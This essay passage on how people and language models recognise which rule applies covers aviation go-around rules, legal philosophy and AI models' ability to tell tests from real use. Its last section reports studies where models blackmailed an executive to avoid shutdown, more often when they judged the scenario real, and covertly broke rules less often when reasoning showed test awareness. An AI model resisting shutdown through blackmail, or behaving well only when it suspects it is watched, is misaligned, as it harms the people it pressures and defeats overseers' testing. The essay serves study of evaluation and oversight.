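| Defect, with no norm active | 5 | 1 |
| Defect, with a norm of cooperation active | 2 | 1 |

Defecting is always better when no norm is active, but when the norm is active, the better choice depends on q, the chance that the other player will cooperate. Cooperating is then better when 3q > 2q + (1 − q), or q > 1/2. A player who puts q at two thirds in a Community Game and at one third in a Wall Street Game should cooperate in the first and defect in the second, even if the norm is active for her in both. This fits the finding of Ellingsen and his colleagues that the label works mainly through expectations. That finding fits less well with the idea that the label determines whether a norm is active, because then a player who had seen her partner cooperate should still have behaved differently under the two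 names.

Better evidence for activation comes from outside such games. In 1990 Robert Cialdini and two colleagues left handbills on car windscreens in a car park and watched whether the drivers dropped them. Some drivers had just seen another person drop one. In a car park already full of litter, this raised the share who littered from 32% to 54%. In a clean one, 14% of drivers littered if they had not seen him and 6% if they had. That difference is small, but if drivers had only been copying him, those who saw him should have littered more. He probably drew their attention to what people normally did there, which differed between the two car parks.

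### When a strong rule beats the right one

People can also apply a rule they know well to a case it doesn't fit. In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason described how this happens. When several rules partly match a situation, a person is more likely to apply one if its conditions match what they see, if it is specific, and if it has often worked before. Reason called this past success the rule's strength.

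James Reason divided information into *signs*, which match the conditions of a rule, *countersigns*, which indicate that the case is an exception, and *non-signs*, which are irrelevant. A person may notice the signs, miss the countersigns among everything else going on, and apply a rule that Reason called "strong but wrong". The air traffic controller who took a hijacking for a crash in 2001 seems to have done something like this. An aircraft that vanishes from the screen and stops answering has usually suffered some failure. The turn off course could have been a countersign, but a crippled aircraft might also have turned.

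Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 how strongly a practised rule can influence people. He asked them to measure out amounts of water using three jars, A, B and C. In a series of practice problems, the only method that worked was to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice. They then had to get 20 units with jars of 23, 49 and 3. The practised method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does the simpler 23 − 3. Most people used the long method, while people who hadn't had the practice problems generally found the short one. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the long method gives 42. Many of the people who had practised it failed to solve this problem, although 28 − 3 gives the answer.

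Intending to look for a better solution may not help much once a familiar one has come to mind. In 2008 Merim Bilalić and two colleagues gave expert chess players a position with a familiar way to checkmate and a less familiar but faster one. The players found the familiar solution and said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they had already found.

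These experiments show that a practised method can keep people from using a better one, but they don't establish how often this happens at work. An accident investigator can't measure how strong a rule was for an operator and usually infers it from the mistake it is meant to explain, which makes the explanation partly circular. Rules also become strong because they are usually right, and the controller would have been correct about most aircraft that disappeared in that way.

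### The stable-approach rule

Airline pilots have an unusually exact rule for landing. If the aircraft is outside set limits for speed, descent rate, flight path or thrust at a certain height, they must abandon the approach and go around. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes an alert to crews: "Never attempt to 'save' an unstabilized approach." The limits are numerical and the instruments display most of the relevant readings, so we might expect pilots to recognise the case easily.

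The Flight Safety Foundation concluded in a 2017 project that crews comply with go-around policies in only about 3% of unstable approaches. The UK CAA's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) reports that the number of recorded landings from unstable approaches has increased, based on incident reports and operators' data.

In 2015 Richard Clewley and Edward Stupple tested whether pilots are more likely to fail to apply this rule in complex conditions. They varied *uncertainty*, how hard it is to tell where the situation is heading, and *dynamism*, how much it changes over time. Both made failures more likely, and the two interacted, meaning that the effect of one depended on the level of the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that pilots fail to apply the rule in 10% of simple approaches, and in 20% of those with either uncertainty or dynamism alone. If the two effects simply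 added up, pilots would fail in 30% of approaches that had both. If each factor strengthened the other's effect, they might fail in 45%.

Clewley and Nixon explain that the 2015 article distinguishes several conditions a rule can be in. Demanding circumstances make a rule *vulnerable*. It may then become *fragile*, meaning that people are likely to carry out only part of it or miss its aim, or it may *fail*, meaning that they don't carry it out at all. The experiment is useful because the researchers varied the conditions themselves, which accident investigators can't do. It supports the idea that an exact rule can fail when it's hard to recognise the case it applies to. But pilots in an uncertain situation may also be less willing to go around because they think things will improve, and the number of failures doesn't show whether this or a failure to recognise the case was the reason.

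### Asiana 214

The Asiana Airlines crash at San Francisco in 2013, described earlier, probably involved both problems. According to the American accident investigators, the crew should have gone around at 500 feet, about half a minute before the impact. The aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute, above the limit of 1,000, and its engines were at idle. But its speed was close to the target, and it was coming down towards the correct path from above. A pilot who checked only speed and position as it crossed that path would have seen an almost perfect approach. The problem was where the aircraft was heading, which is what Clewley and Stupple's two variables concern.

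The pilot flying also thought that the automatic throttle would maintain the speed, but it had stopped doing so. His belief gave him a reason not to treat the idle engines as a sign that he had misjudged the situation.

The investigators found that the crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but didn't begin to go around until they were below 100 feet. By then the aircraft could no longer climb away in time. The failure to go around at 500 feet looks like a failure to recognise the case. Such a failure doesn't seem to fully explain the delay after 200 feet, because by then the pilots knew that the approach had gone badly wrong.

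### Knowing that the rule applies, and continuing anyway

Other evidence confirms that pilots often continue for more than one reason. In research for the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots who had continued an unstable approach recalled being less aware of their situation than those who had gone around. When they rated 16 possible influences on their decision, they gave the highest ratings to their crew's ability to compensate, including its experience. This suggests that many knew something was wrong but expected to fix it. But they gave these reasons in hindsight, and a pilot may prefer to say that he was skilled enough to continue rather than that he didn't notice the problem.

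Cambridge University Press' *Why pilots sometimes persist when it's safer to stop* describes *cognitive lockup*, the tendency to stay with a nearly finished task when a more important one comes up. Close to the runway, a go-around can feel like a failure, and switching takes mental effort. Albright's simpler explanation, in *Three Steps to Stabilized Approaches, Part 2* (2022), is that most pilots don't really believe in the rule.

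Pilots' experience gives them some reason for disbelief. Suppose a pilot has flown 40 unstable approaches, continued 39 of them, and landed safely each time. He has learned 39 times that he can break the rule without harm. This could make "continue to land" a strong rule in Reason's sense. Dekker describes how past success can make small departures from a rule seem normal, each only slightly larger than the last. Eventually the pilot may see the descent rate clearly but no longer regard it as a sign of an unstable approach.

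Poor compliance alone is weak evidence that people fail to recognise the case, because they may recognise it and still disagree with the rule. A clearer warning may help a pilot who hasn't noticed the descent rate, but it is unlikely to persuade one who thinks the limit is silly.

### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a different difficulty, which remains even when a person sees everything relevant and wants to obey. In a 1958 article, he imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart said that a general word has a *core* of settled meaning and a *penumbra* of debatable cases. In the penumbra, a judge can't get the answer from the rule by logic alone and has to decide what the law should be taken to cover.

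Lon Fuller replied in the same year that even the core depends on what the rule is for. He imagined patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the rule forbids it. If the rule is meant to keep the park quiet and safe, the memorial seems harmless.

In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020), Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida tested how ordinary people judge such cases, using examples in which a rule's wording and purpose conflicted. Both affected whether people thought someone had broken the rule, but the wording had more influence overall. Purpose had more influence when people judged spontaneously, and wording had more when they were encouraged to think analytically. These results give some support to both philosophers, but they don't settle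 how a judge ought to decide.

Hart's argument doesn't imply that most cases fall in the penumbra, or that an official can decide the clear ones however he likes. The park rule clearly covers a lorry, even though a bicycle is a hard case. The problem also differs from the one on Asiana 214, because more information might have settled whether that approach was outside the limits, but it can't settle whether a bicycle is a vehicle.

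Writing another rule for the unclear cases still leaves us with cases to judge. If the rule says that "a vehicle is anything with wheels that can carry a person", we still have to decide whether that includes a pushchair or a wheelchair. Immanuel Kant noticed in 1781 that if we need a second rule to decide which cases fall under the first, we need a third to apply the second, and so on without end. He concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach as a set of rules.

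Ludwig Wittgenstein took this further in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined a pupil who has learned to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8. After 1,000 he writes 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can give him another explanation, but he could misapply that as well. Any finite set of examples fits more than one continuation, and each interpretation of the rule must itself be interpreted.

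Some philosophers, most famously Saul Kripke in 1982, have read this as a sceptical argument that no fact about a person determines which rule he is following. Many others reject that reading, partly because Wittgenstein went on to call the puzzle a misunderstanding. He said there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that we show in how we act from case to case. People with the same training generally write 1,002 after 1,000.

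No set of rules can remove the need for judgement, because applying even the last rule takes some. But someone who writes procedures can replace a hard judgement with an easier one. For example, trained pilots will agree far more often about whether the descent rate is above 1,000 feet a minute than about whether an approach is dangerous.

### Sharper triggers

An exact trigger makes agreement easier, but somebody still has to check whether it has been met. Flying's *The Human Factor* recommends the *two-challenge rule*, which gives part of this job to the other pilot, who calls out when the aircraft is outside the limits. If the pilot flying hasn't corrected the deviation after two calls, they must go around. The pilot flying no longer has to notice for himself that the approach has become unstable, which should help against cognitive lockup. However, the other pilot may miss it too, as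 apparently happened on Asiana 214, or may be reluctant to challenge a senior colleague.

Exact limits also separate dangerous approaches from safe ones imperfectly. An approach descending at 990 feet a minute in a gusty wind may be more dangerous than one at 1,010 in calm air, but only the second breaks the limit. Pilots who see many harmless approaches break a limit may stop believing in it. To address this, the guidelines from the 2017 project suggested that airlines could have crews check the approach at 1,000 and 500 feet and give them until 300 feet to correct any deviations. This reduces the safety margin in the hope that crews will obey the remaining limit. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many more crews would go around and how often 300 feet would be too late.

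### Defaults for unclear cases

Another remedy is to decide in advance what people should do when they can't tell which case they are in, for example "if in doubt, go around". How much doubt should justify going around depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a serious landing accident is 500 times as bad as an unnecessary go-around, counting the go-around's fuel, delay and own risks. Going around is then better when the chance of an accident from continuing is above 1 in 500, or 0.2%.

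A pilot who is 99% sure of landing safely should therefore go around, but he probably wouldn't say he was in doubt. A default that depends on people feeling unsure will fail when they are wrongly confident. This is a reason to combine the default with an exact trigger, which can apply however confident the pilot feels.

Defaults are also useful when rules conflict. In *Decision-making in complex environments under time pressure and risk of critical irreversibility*, Le Bris, Madrid-Guijarro and Martin (2019) give the example of a naval commander whose rules for concealing submarines conflict with his rules for fighting aircraft. They propose *meta rules*, which prioritise the other rules according to what will keep the ship or organisation intact. In their study of French Naval Academy cadets working as bridge teams, meta rules helped to explain statistically why teams that used rules were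 more reliable. Meta rules may improve decisions, or capable teams may use more rules of every kind. A commander who relies on a meta rule still has to judge what threatens the ship most.

### Strict compliance or discretion

Dekker thinks that organisations should help people learn when to adapt a procedure, rather than just pressing them to comply. He describes a double bind in which people are blamed for being inflexible if they stick to a procedure in the wrong circumstances, and for breaking the rules if they adapt it and that goes wrong. More pressure to comply makes them wait for stronger evidence before they adapt, which can take too long in an emergency. He writes that the firefighters who died in the 1949 Mann Gulch forest fire in Montana were those who followed the rule to carry their tools everywhere.

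Dekker's main example is less convincing. In 1998 the crew of a Swissair flight noticed smoke off Nova Scotia. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly, but the captain insisted on going through the checklists, and the aircraft crashed near Halifax, killing all 229 people on board. Canadian investigators reported in 2003, shortly after Dekker finished his article, that the crew could not have reached Halifax before the fire made a safe landing impossible, even if they had begun descending as soon as they noticed the smell. The captain's choice may still have been poor given what he knew, but a different one would probably not have saved the flight.

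The case for strict compliance is strong. In his introduction to Le Coze and Journé's *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety* (2024), Le Coze argues that countries have made work and transport much safer by writing rules and enforcing them, often against commercial pressure. His examples also show that rules can be bad. In 1842 a train caught fire at Meudon in France, and 55 passengers died, many because the railway routinely locked the carriage doors. The remedy was a better rule rather than more discretion.

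Dekker objects that accident investigators exaggerate the importance of rule-breaking because they seldom look at how often people break the same rules safely. This is a good objection, but we can make a rough comparison for unstable approaches. The Flight Safety Foundation found that unstable approaches were a causal factor in 66% of 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach and landing, while airlines' data suggest that only about 4% of all approaches are unstable. If both figures hold for the same flights, an unstable approach is nearly 50 times as likely as a stable one to end in an accident or serious incident. The figures come from different periods, and bad weather could cause both the instability and the accident. The true effect of instability is therefore probably smaller, though it would have to be far smaller to make the rule pointless.

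Whether discretion does better than a strict rule depends largely on how well people recognise the dangerous cases. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 unstable approaches would end in an accident if the crews continued, with the same invented costs as before. A strict rule means 1,000 go-arounds, at a cost of 1,000. If crews instead use their judgement, and go around in 80% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones, they make only 114 go-arounds, but the four remaining accidents bring the total cost to 2,114. If they recognised 95% of the dangerous cases, the total would fall to 617. Discretion is better only when crews recognise more than about 91% of the dangerous cases. An individual pilot can't easily tell whether he recognises that many, since he sees so few accidents.

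Both sides cite aircraft carriers as support. Le Bris and colleagues draw on research that attributes the reliability of such organisations to strict compliance with rules and norms. Dekker cites other research, which found that carrier crews had written down little of how they worked. The two findings are compatible, because sailors can learn an unwritten routine by practice and follow it strictly. This weakens carriers equally as evidence for adapting, which is how Dekker uses them, and as evidence for thick manuals.

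Gudela Grote, in a chapter of Le Coze and Journé's book, suggests using different types of rule for different levels of uncertainty. An *action rule* describes exactly what to do, a *process rule* guides people in working out what to do, and a *goal rule* only sets priorities. An airline might keep an action rule for unstable approaches, which are common and well understood, and use goal rules for faults that nobody has foreseen. This seems more sensible than choosing either compliance or discretion for every case, but the crew must still judge whether anyone foresaw the fault they are facing.

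Dekker admits that how to teach people to adapt well "remains elusive". One of his more practical examples comes from the researcher Goteman, who noticed that busy airline pilots drop some tasks before others. Goteman proposed that airlines decide beforehand which tasks pilots may drop, and train them to drop those first. Pilots would then have much less to work out in an emergency, but they would still have to recognise that they were in one.

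## How language models judge what situation they are in

A *language model*, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, has little besides the text it receives to judge its situation by, whereas a pilot in an emergency can read the instruments, feel the aircraft shake and ask a colleague. Many companies now use these models as *agents*, which carry out tasks by running commands, reading files and sending messages, and get the results back as text. An agent may have to judge what kind of fault a computer has, or whether a customer is honest. It may also have to judge whether the computer and the customer are real, because developers test models in simulated workplaces before releasing them.

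### Two meanings of situational awareness

People who study pilots and other operators usually follow the engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1995 described situational awareness as having three levels: perceiving the relevant things in one's surroundings, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot on Air France 447 who had all three would have noticed that the aircraft was losing height with its nose up, understood that it had stalled, and foreseen that it would hit the sea unless somebody pushed the nose down.

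Researchers who study language models use "situational awareness" to mean a model's understanding of its own position. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 definition under which a model is situationally aware if it knows that it is a model and can recognise whether it is in testing or in real use. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels. At the first, a system identifies itself as an AI, and at the second, it distinguishes contexts such as tests and real use. The higher levels concern its training, the consequences of its outputs for its own future, and predictions of its own behaviour.

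An agent can do well in one sense and badly in the other. For example, it might diagnose a database fault correctly but be wrong about whether the database is real. Some benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) mix the two. *AwarenessBench* (2026) counts inferring the causes of nearby events and adapting a plan as parts of situational awareness, which is close to Endsley's meaning, but it also includes judging which stage the model is in. A single score for all of these would be hard to interpret.

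Researchers call the second of the five levels *evaluation awareness*. They use the term both for a model's ability to tell when it is being tested and for its tendency to suppose that it is. The two can differ a lot. A student might easily tell a mock exam from a real one if asked, but never think about the difference while taking the exam.

### From written scripts to learned expectations

Early AI researchers tried to write event schemas into their programs. In *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977), Roger Schank and Robert Abelson set out a script for eating at a restaurant, with roles such as customer and waiter, and scenes for entering, ordering, eating and leaving. Their group at Yale used such scripts in a program called SAM. Given a story in which John ordered lobster, paid and left, SAM could infer that he had eaten it.

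The program could do this only for situations that someone had scripted. If the kitchen caught fire while John was waiting, the program would also need a fire script and a rule for switching to it. Choosing the right script was also difficult. A later Yale program, FRUMP, skimmed news reports by matching them to short scripts. According to a much-repeated story, it was given a report that the Pope's death had shaken the western hemisphere, and it reported an earthquake. Shaking is a valid cue to earthquakes in Rosch's sense, but the program could not recognise that the word was being used figuratively.

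Nobody writes scripts for a language model. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and text about restaurants and fires is predictable partly because such events have a usual course. A model can therefore continue the story of the burning restaurant sensibly. Schank and Abelson could look up what SAM would predict after the ordering scene, but nobody can simply read what a language model has learned. To find out how it has classified a situation, researchers have to ask it, read its written reasoning, study its internal activity or watch what it does. They don't know whether a model settles on one kind of situation before it acts, and it is no clearer whether people do.

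### The cues a model has

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete some old customer records. Many details could be cues to whether the records are real, but none of these invented ones would settle it:

| Cue | What suggests a test | How it could be real |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The request is as tidy as an exam question | Some people write tidily |
| File names | The folder is called "scenario_07" | The office numbers its planning documents |
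| Dates | The calendar is two years behind | The clock on an old machine is wrong |
| How systems respond | Every colleague answers emails within a second | They have all set up automatic replies |

A single out-of-place detail can be enough to make a model suspect that it is being tested. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3 Opus, while searching documents for a planted sentence, suggested that someone had inserted it "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) describe this in *EvalDetectBench* as the first anecdotal sign of evaluation awareness.

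Li and her colleagues measure how well language models recognise a situation by showing them transcripts of conversations and asking 20 questions about them. Some questions are direct, such as whether the transcript comes from a test. Others are about less obvious cues, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone, or whether the person asking seems to already know what a good answer looks like.

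The answers show that "test" covers more than one kind of situation. For transcripts from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic office work, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 almost always answered that the motive was to get a practical task done. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually answered a benchmark. Both answers are reasonable, because people can use a realistic task as a test.

Irrelevant cues can also affect how a model judges a situation. Li and colleagues had six models rate how much coding conversations seemed like real use. The conversations were all real, and each of the six models had taken part in some of them. All six rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Which model had taken part explained 11% of the variation in the ratings, when ideally it would have explained none.

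A model mostly lacks an independent way to check what situation it is in. On 11 September 2001, the officer who asked whether a hijacking was real or an exercise could rely on the air traffic controller's answer. A model can generate the same question, but the reply arrives as text through the same channel as everything else, and whoever designed a test could have written it. Dates are also hard to check, because a model's training text ends at some point and genuine files from after that point may look invented.

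### Does a model have anything like a prototype?

Language models show some of the typicality effects that Rosch found in people, though not very closely. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) paired examples of everyday Italian concepts, one that people named readily and one that they seldom named, and tested which of the two a model assigned the higher probability in a sentence of the form "X is a type of Y". Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, assigned the higher probability to the readily named example 47% of the time when the two differed little and 61% when they differed a lot. Guessing would give 50%. Earlier studies had found only a moderate correlation between people's typicality judgements and those of models. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared models with classic human data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, and found that the models formed categories broadly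 like people's but captured the finer distinctions less well.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gives stronger evidence by using a model's internal representations of objects to compare prototype and exemplar methods of sorting them. The prototype method did best, putting about 91% of the objects in the right category. So the model's representations are arranged in a way that suits sorting by prototype. But the researchers did the sorting, and the model may do nothing similar when it answers a question.

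Events seem to be harder for models than objects. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models do not reliably treat impossible events as less likely than improbable ones. In one example, models gave a higher probability to a brake putting a parking ticket on a car than to an explorer doing so. A brake is more closely related to cars, but it can't issue tickets. However, *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found that models' internal representations reflect human judgements of how plausible an event is. A model may therefore encode a distinction that its predictions don't consistently follow.

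The same approach works for the distinction between tests and real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models (models whose internal workings anyone can inspect) 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair stated that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They recorded the model's internal activity a(x), a long list of numbers, at the end of each prompt x, and calculated:

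v = average over the pairs of [a(real-user prompt) − a(evaluator prompt)]

score(x) = a(x) · v ÷ |v|

The score measures how far a new prompt lies towards the real-user side. Researchers call this kind of measurement a *probe*. With a cut-off halfway between the two averages, the probe classifies each new prompt by which average is closer, so it is a prototype model with two prototypes.

The researchers then tried the probe on real conversations and on questions from a benchmark for honesty. They report the results as *AUROC*, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best layer of each model scored above 0.7, though some layers did worse than chance. Picking the best of many layers somewhat inflates the result.

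But a probe may only be detecting what tests usually look like. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on a single open model, using benchmark questions as examples of tests and ordinary chats as examples of real use. She then had real requests rewritten as quiz questions and word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of these as tests, but none of her conversational test items, so it was using surface similarity.

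When Devbunova trained a second probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all the conversational test items. This suggests that the model encodes something beyond format. However, the conversational items all came from one collection of dialogues, so the probe may have learned to recognise that collection. Neither probe flagged any prompts from the benchmarks of harmful requests she also tried.

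### How well models distinguish tests from real use

In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the *Situational Awareness Dataset*, the first large benchmark of what language models know about themselves and their position. It covers seven aspects of this knowledge, and in one part the model must judge whether short excerpts come from a test or from real use. According to *As a Language Model* (2026), models trained only to predict text scored above chance, and models also trained to follow instructions scored noticeably higher. The scores correlate moderately with those on a general knowledge benchmark, so they may partly measure general ability.

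In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each was a test. The best score was an AUROC of 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. Devbunova gives the study's human baseline as 0.92, while *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 0.819, possibly because it used only the chat transcripts.

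Li and colleagues updated the method with 746 transcripts, 413 of them tests, and chose the best questions for each model separately. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. Nobody has tested human judges on the new transcripts, so these scores don't show that models now do better than people.

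Open models do worse. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 of them on 500 chat transcripts, and 24 did better than chance, with a top score of 0.714. Training models to follow instructions raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. On Devbunova's prompts, which separate format from purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well before did no better than chance.

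*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, describes the evidence on situational awareness as conflicting. It raises the concern that a model may recognise a public benchmark only because the questions were in its training text. This matters for judging whether a model understands its position, but less for a developer, whose test result is misleading if the model behaves differently on the benchmark, however it recognised it. The negative studies in the review also date from 2024 and 2025, before the models that now score highest.

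### What models mention without being asked

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers search this text for remarks about being in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that such remarks had risen from 2% to 20.6% of cases during an experimental OpenAI training run. At about the same time, Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening". Li and colleagues reported that the rate of remarks about being in a test had risen from 20% to 80% during that model's training.

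The most detailed recent figures are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release in September:

| Model | Setting | Reasoning mentions a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's tests, very high effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's tests, very high effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
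| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulation of OpenAI's own coding work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulation of OpenAI's own coding work | 9.6% |
| A mix of models | The original coding work | 0.76% |

The last three rows are especially useful because they start from the same tasks. OpenAI took real conversations between its staff and earlier models and had each new model write the next turn, while another program imitated the computer system's responses. Astra mentioned tests at about 13 times the rate in the original work. Sol faced the same imitation and mentioned tests much less, so some of the increase must come from Astra itself. We can't tell how much of the rest comes from flaws in the imitation, because the original work involved a mix of models and Astra never did the tasks for real.

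OpenAI puts more weight on a direct comparison, in which Sol had to pick the real version from a pair. Sol picked Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, whereas a perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compared an improved kind of safety test with an older one. The models being tested judged the new version more realistic in 62% to 82% of comparisons, depending on the model. However, a test can be much more realistic than older ones and still be easy to distinguish from real work.

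In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that stated evaluation awareness, where a model says it thinks it is being tested, is "significantly higher than in prior models". The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic also found more of it in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7, although one of its automated tests gave the opposite result. Anthropic apparently thinks that test was wrong.

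High rates have already affected what testers are willing to conclude. Partly for this reason, Apollo Research does not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra as substantial evidence about the model's real tendencies. Heidari and colleagues mention another case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a formal assessment of an Anthropic model.

### Why most suspected tests may be real

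A model that distinguishes tests from real use fairly well can still be wrong most of the time when it suspects a test. Suppose, with invented rates, that 1% of the contexts a model meets are tests, and that it flags 80% of tests and 20% of real uses. In 10,000 contexts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Real uses | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,060 | 7,940 | 10,000 |

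Of the 2,060 contexts it flags, 1,980 are real, which is 96%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a test after a flag is

0.8 × 0.01 ÷ (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) = 0.039

The flag has made a test almost four times as likely as before, but it is still unlikely.

These rates amount to an AUROC of 0.80, which is within the range that Li and colleagues measured. But more than half of the transcripts in their collection were tests. If a model with the same rates flagged transcripts there, 83% of its flags would be correct, compared with 4% in the example. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on how common tests are.

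If 1% of contexts are tests, the model would have to flag no more than about 0.8% of real uses for half its flags to be right. It could also wait for more evidence. Each cue in the example is four times as common in tests as in real use, so three independent cues would raise the probability of a test to 39%, and four to 72%. But cues in a transcript are seldom independent. For example, a company whose staff write tidy requests may well have tidy folders too.

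Measured rates can be less informative than the invented ones. Donnelly and colleagues searched the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, for remarks about being evaluated. They found such remarks for 14.0% of the prompts in one benchmark of harmful requests and for 9.5% of prompts from real users. If 1% of the model's prompts came from that benchmark and the rest from users, a remark would raise the probability that a prompt was a test from 1% to only about 1.5%. Some of those users may have been testing the model themselves, so some of these suspicions may have been correct.

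Nobody knows what base rate, if any, a model uses when judging whether it is being tested. Much of a model's later training consists of tasks that a program grades. If a model learned its base rate from these tasks, it would probably mistake real use for a test far too often, because such tasks are more common in training than in real use.

### Statements, internal signals and behaviour

A model's statements can give a misleading picture of its ability. Donnelly and colleagues report figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, for two versions of Claude:

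| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identifies the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

A developer who read only the reasoning would conclude that evaluation awareness had fallen. The second row suggests the opposite, although the question may have prompted some of the suspicion. Similarly, someone who walks past a shop window without a thought might realise at once that the figure inside was a mannequin if a friend asked about it.

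Models' statements about being tested also match their internal signals poorly. In the study by Heidari and colleagues, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on the honesty benchmark contained no sign of evaluation awareness, although the probe could separate those prompts from real conversations. For individual prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and what the model wrote was never above 0.19, and for most models it was no better than with a randomly chosen direction. The correlations may be low partly because so few outputs mentioned a test.

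Donnelly and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training a version of Qwen3.5-27B to signal when it took a prompt for a test. They then tried to predict the signal from the model's internal activity, using ten probes and two other kinds of method. None of them predicted it reliably, even though the model was responding to obvious cues. The training may have changed the model in ways that made prediction harder, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a probe to detect when a model takes a prompt for a test.

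A signal can influence a model's statements even if it predicts them badly. Heidari and colleagues shifted the internal activity of four models along the direction they had found, towards the evaluator side, while the models were answering. The average score for how clearly an answer shows awareness of a test rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Large shifts also made some models produce empty or garbled answers, so the results at the strongest settings are hard to interpret.

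These judgements may or may not change what a model does. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, each with several different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real. Good behaviour for an examiner's benefit could explain the first drop, but not easily the second. Perhaps the models simply took both additions as a sign that the answer mattered.

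Nayan and colleagues also calculated 15 correlations between their measures of detection, behaviour and internal signals, and only one was statistically significant. Results from other experiments differ on how much detecting a test affects behaviour. According to Donnelly and colleagues, one group found that altering a model's internal signal of being in a test changed how safely it behaved, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Another group added remarks about tests to the reasoning of open models, or removed them, and the models' answers hardly changed.

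The UK AI Security Institute had the same problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer networks. OpenAI reports that the model's reasoning often mentioned that the network might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. The institute could not tell how much this affected the model's behaviour, and has begun further experiments to find out.

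## When an artificial agent misjudges its situation

Before the institute tested GPT-6 Astra, Aengus Lynch and colleagues had found in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) that a model behaved very differently when it thought its situation was real than when it thought it was in a test. They gave language models control of the email at an invented company. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was going to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him.

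*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints parts of Anthropic's account of the study. Models from every major developer tested showed some willingness to do harm, which Anthropic attributed to deliberate reasoning rather than confusion. In a further test, researchers told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% of runs where it said the scenario was a test.

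These figures don't prove that the model's belief caused the difference, because the researchers didn't control which runs the model believed were real. More careful reasoning could make a model more likely both to notice that the emails were contrived and to consider that blackmail is wrong. Or the model might first lean against blackmail and only then add that the scenario was probably a test.

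To test whether a model's belief about its situation affects its behaviour, researchers have to change the belief and leave everything else alone. OpenAI and Apollo Research tried this in 2025 by changing how much a model's written reasoning treated the situation as a test. The more awareness of a test the reasoning showed, the less often the model covertly broke rules. But other groups made similar changes to other models and found weak or inconsistent effects.

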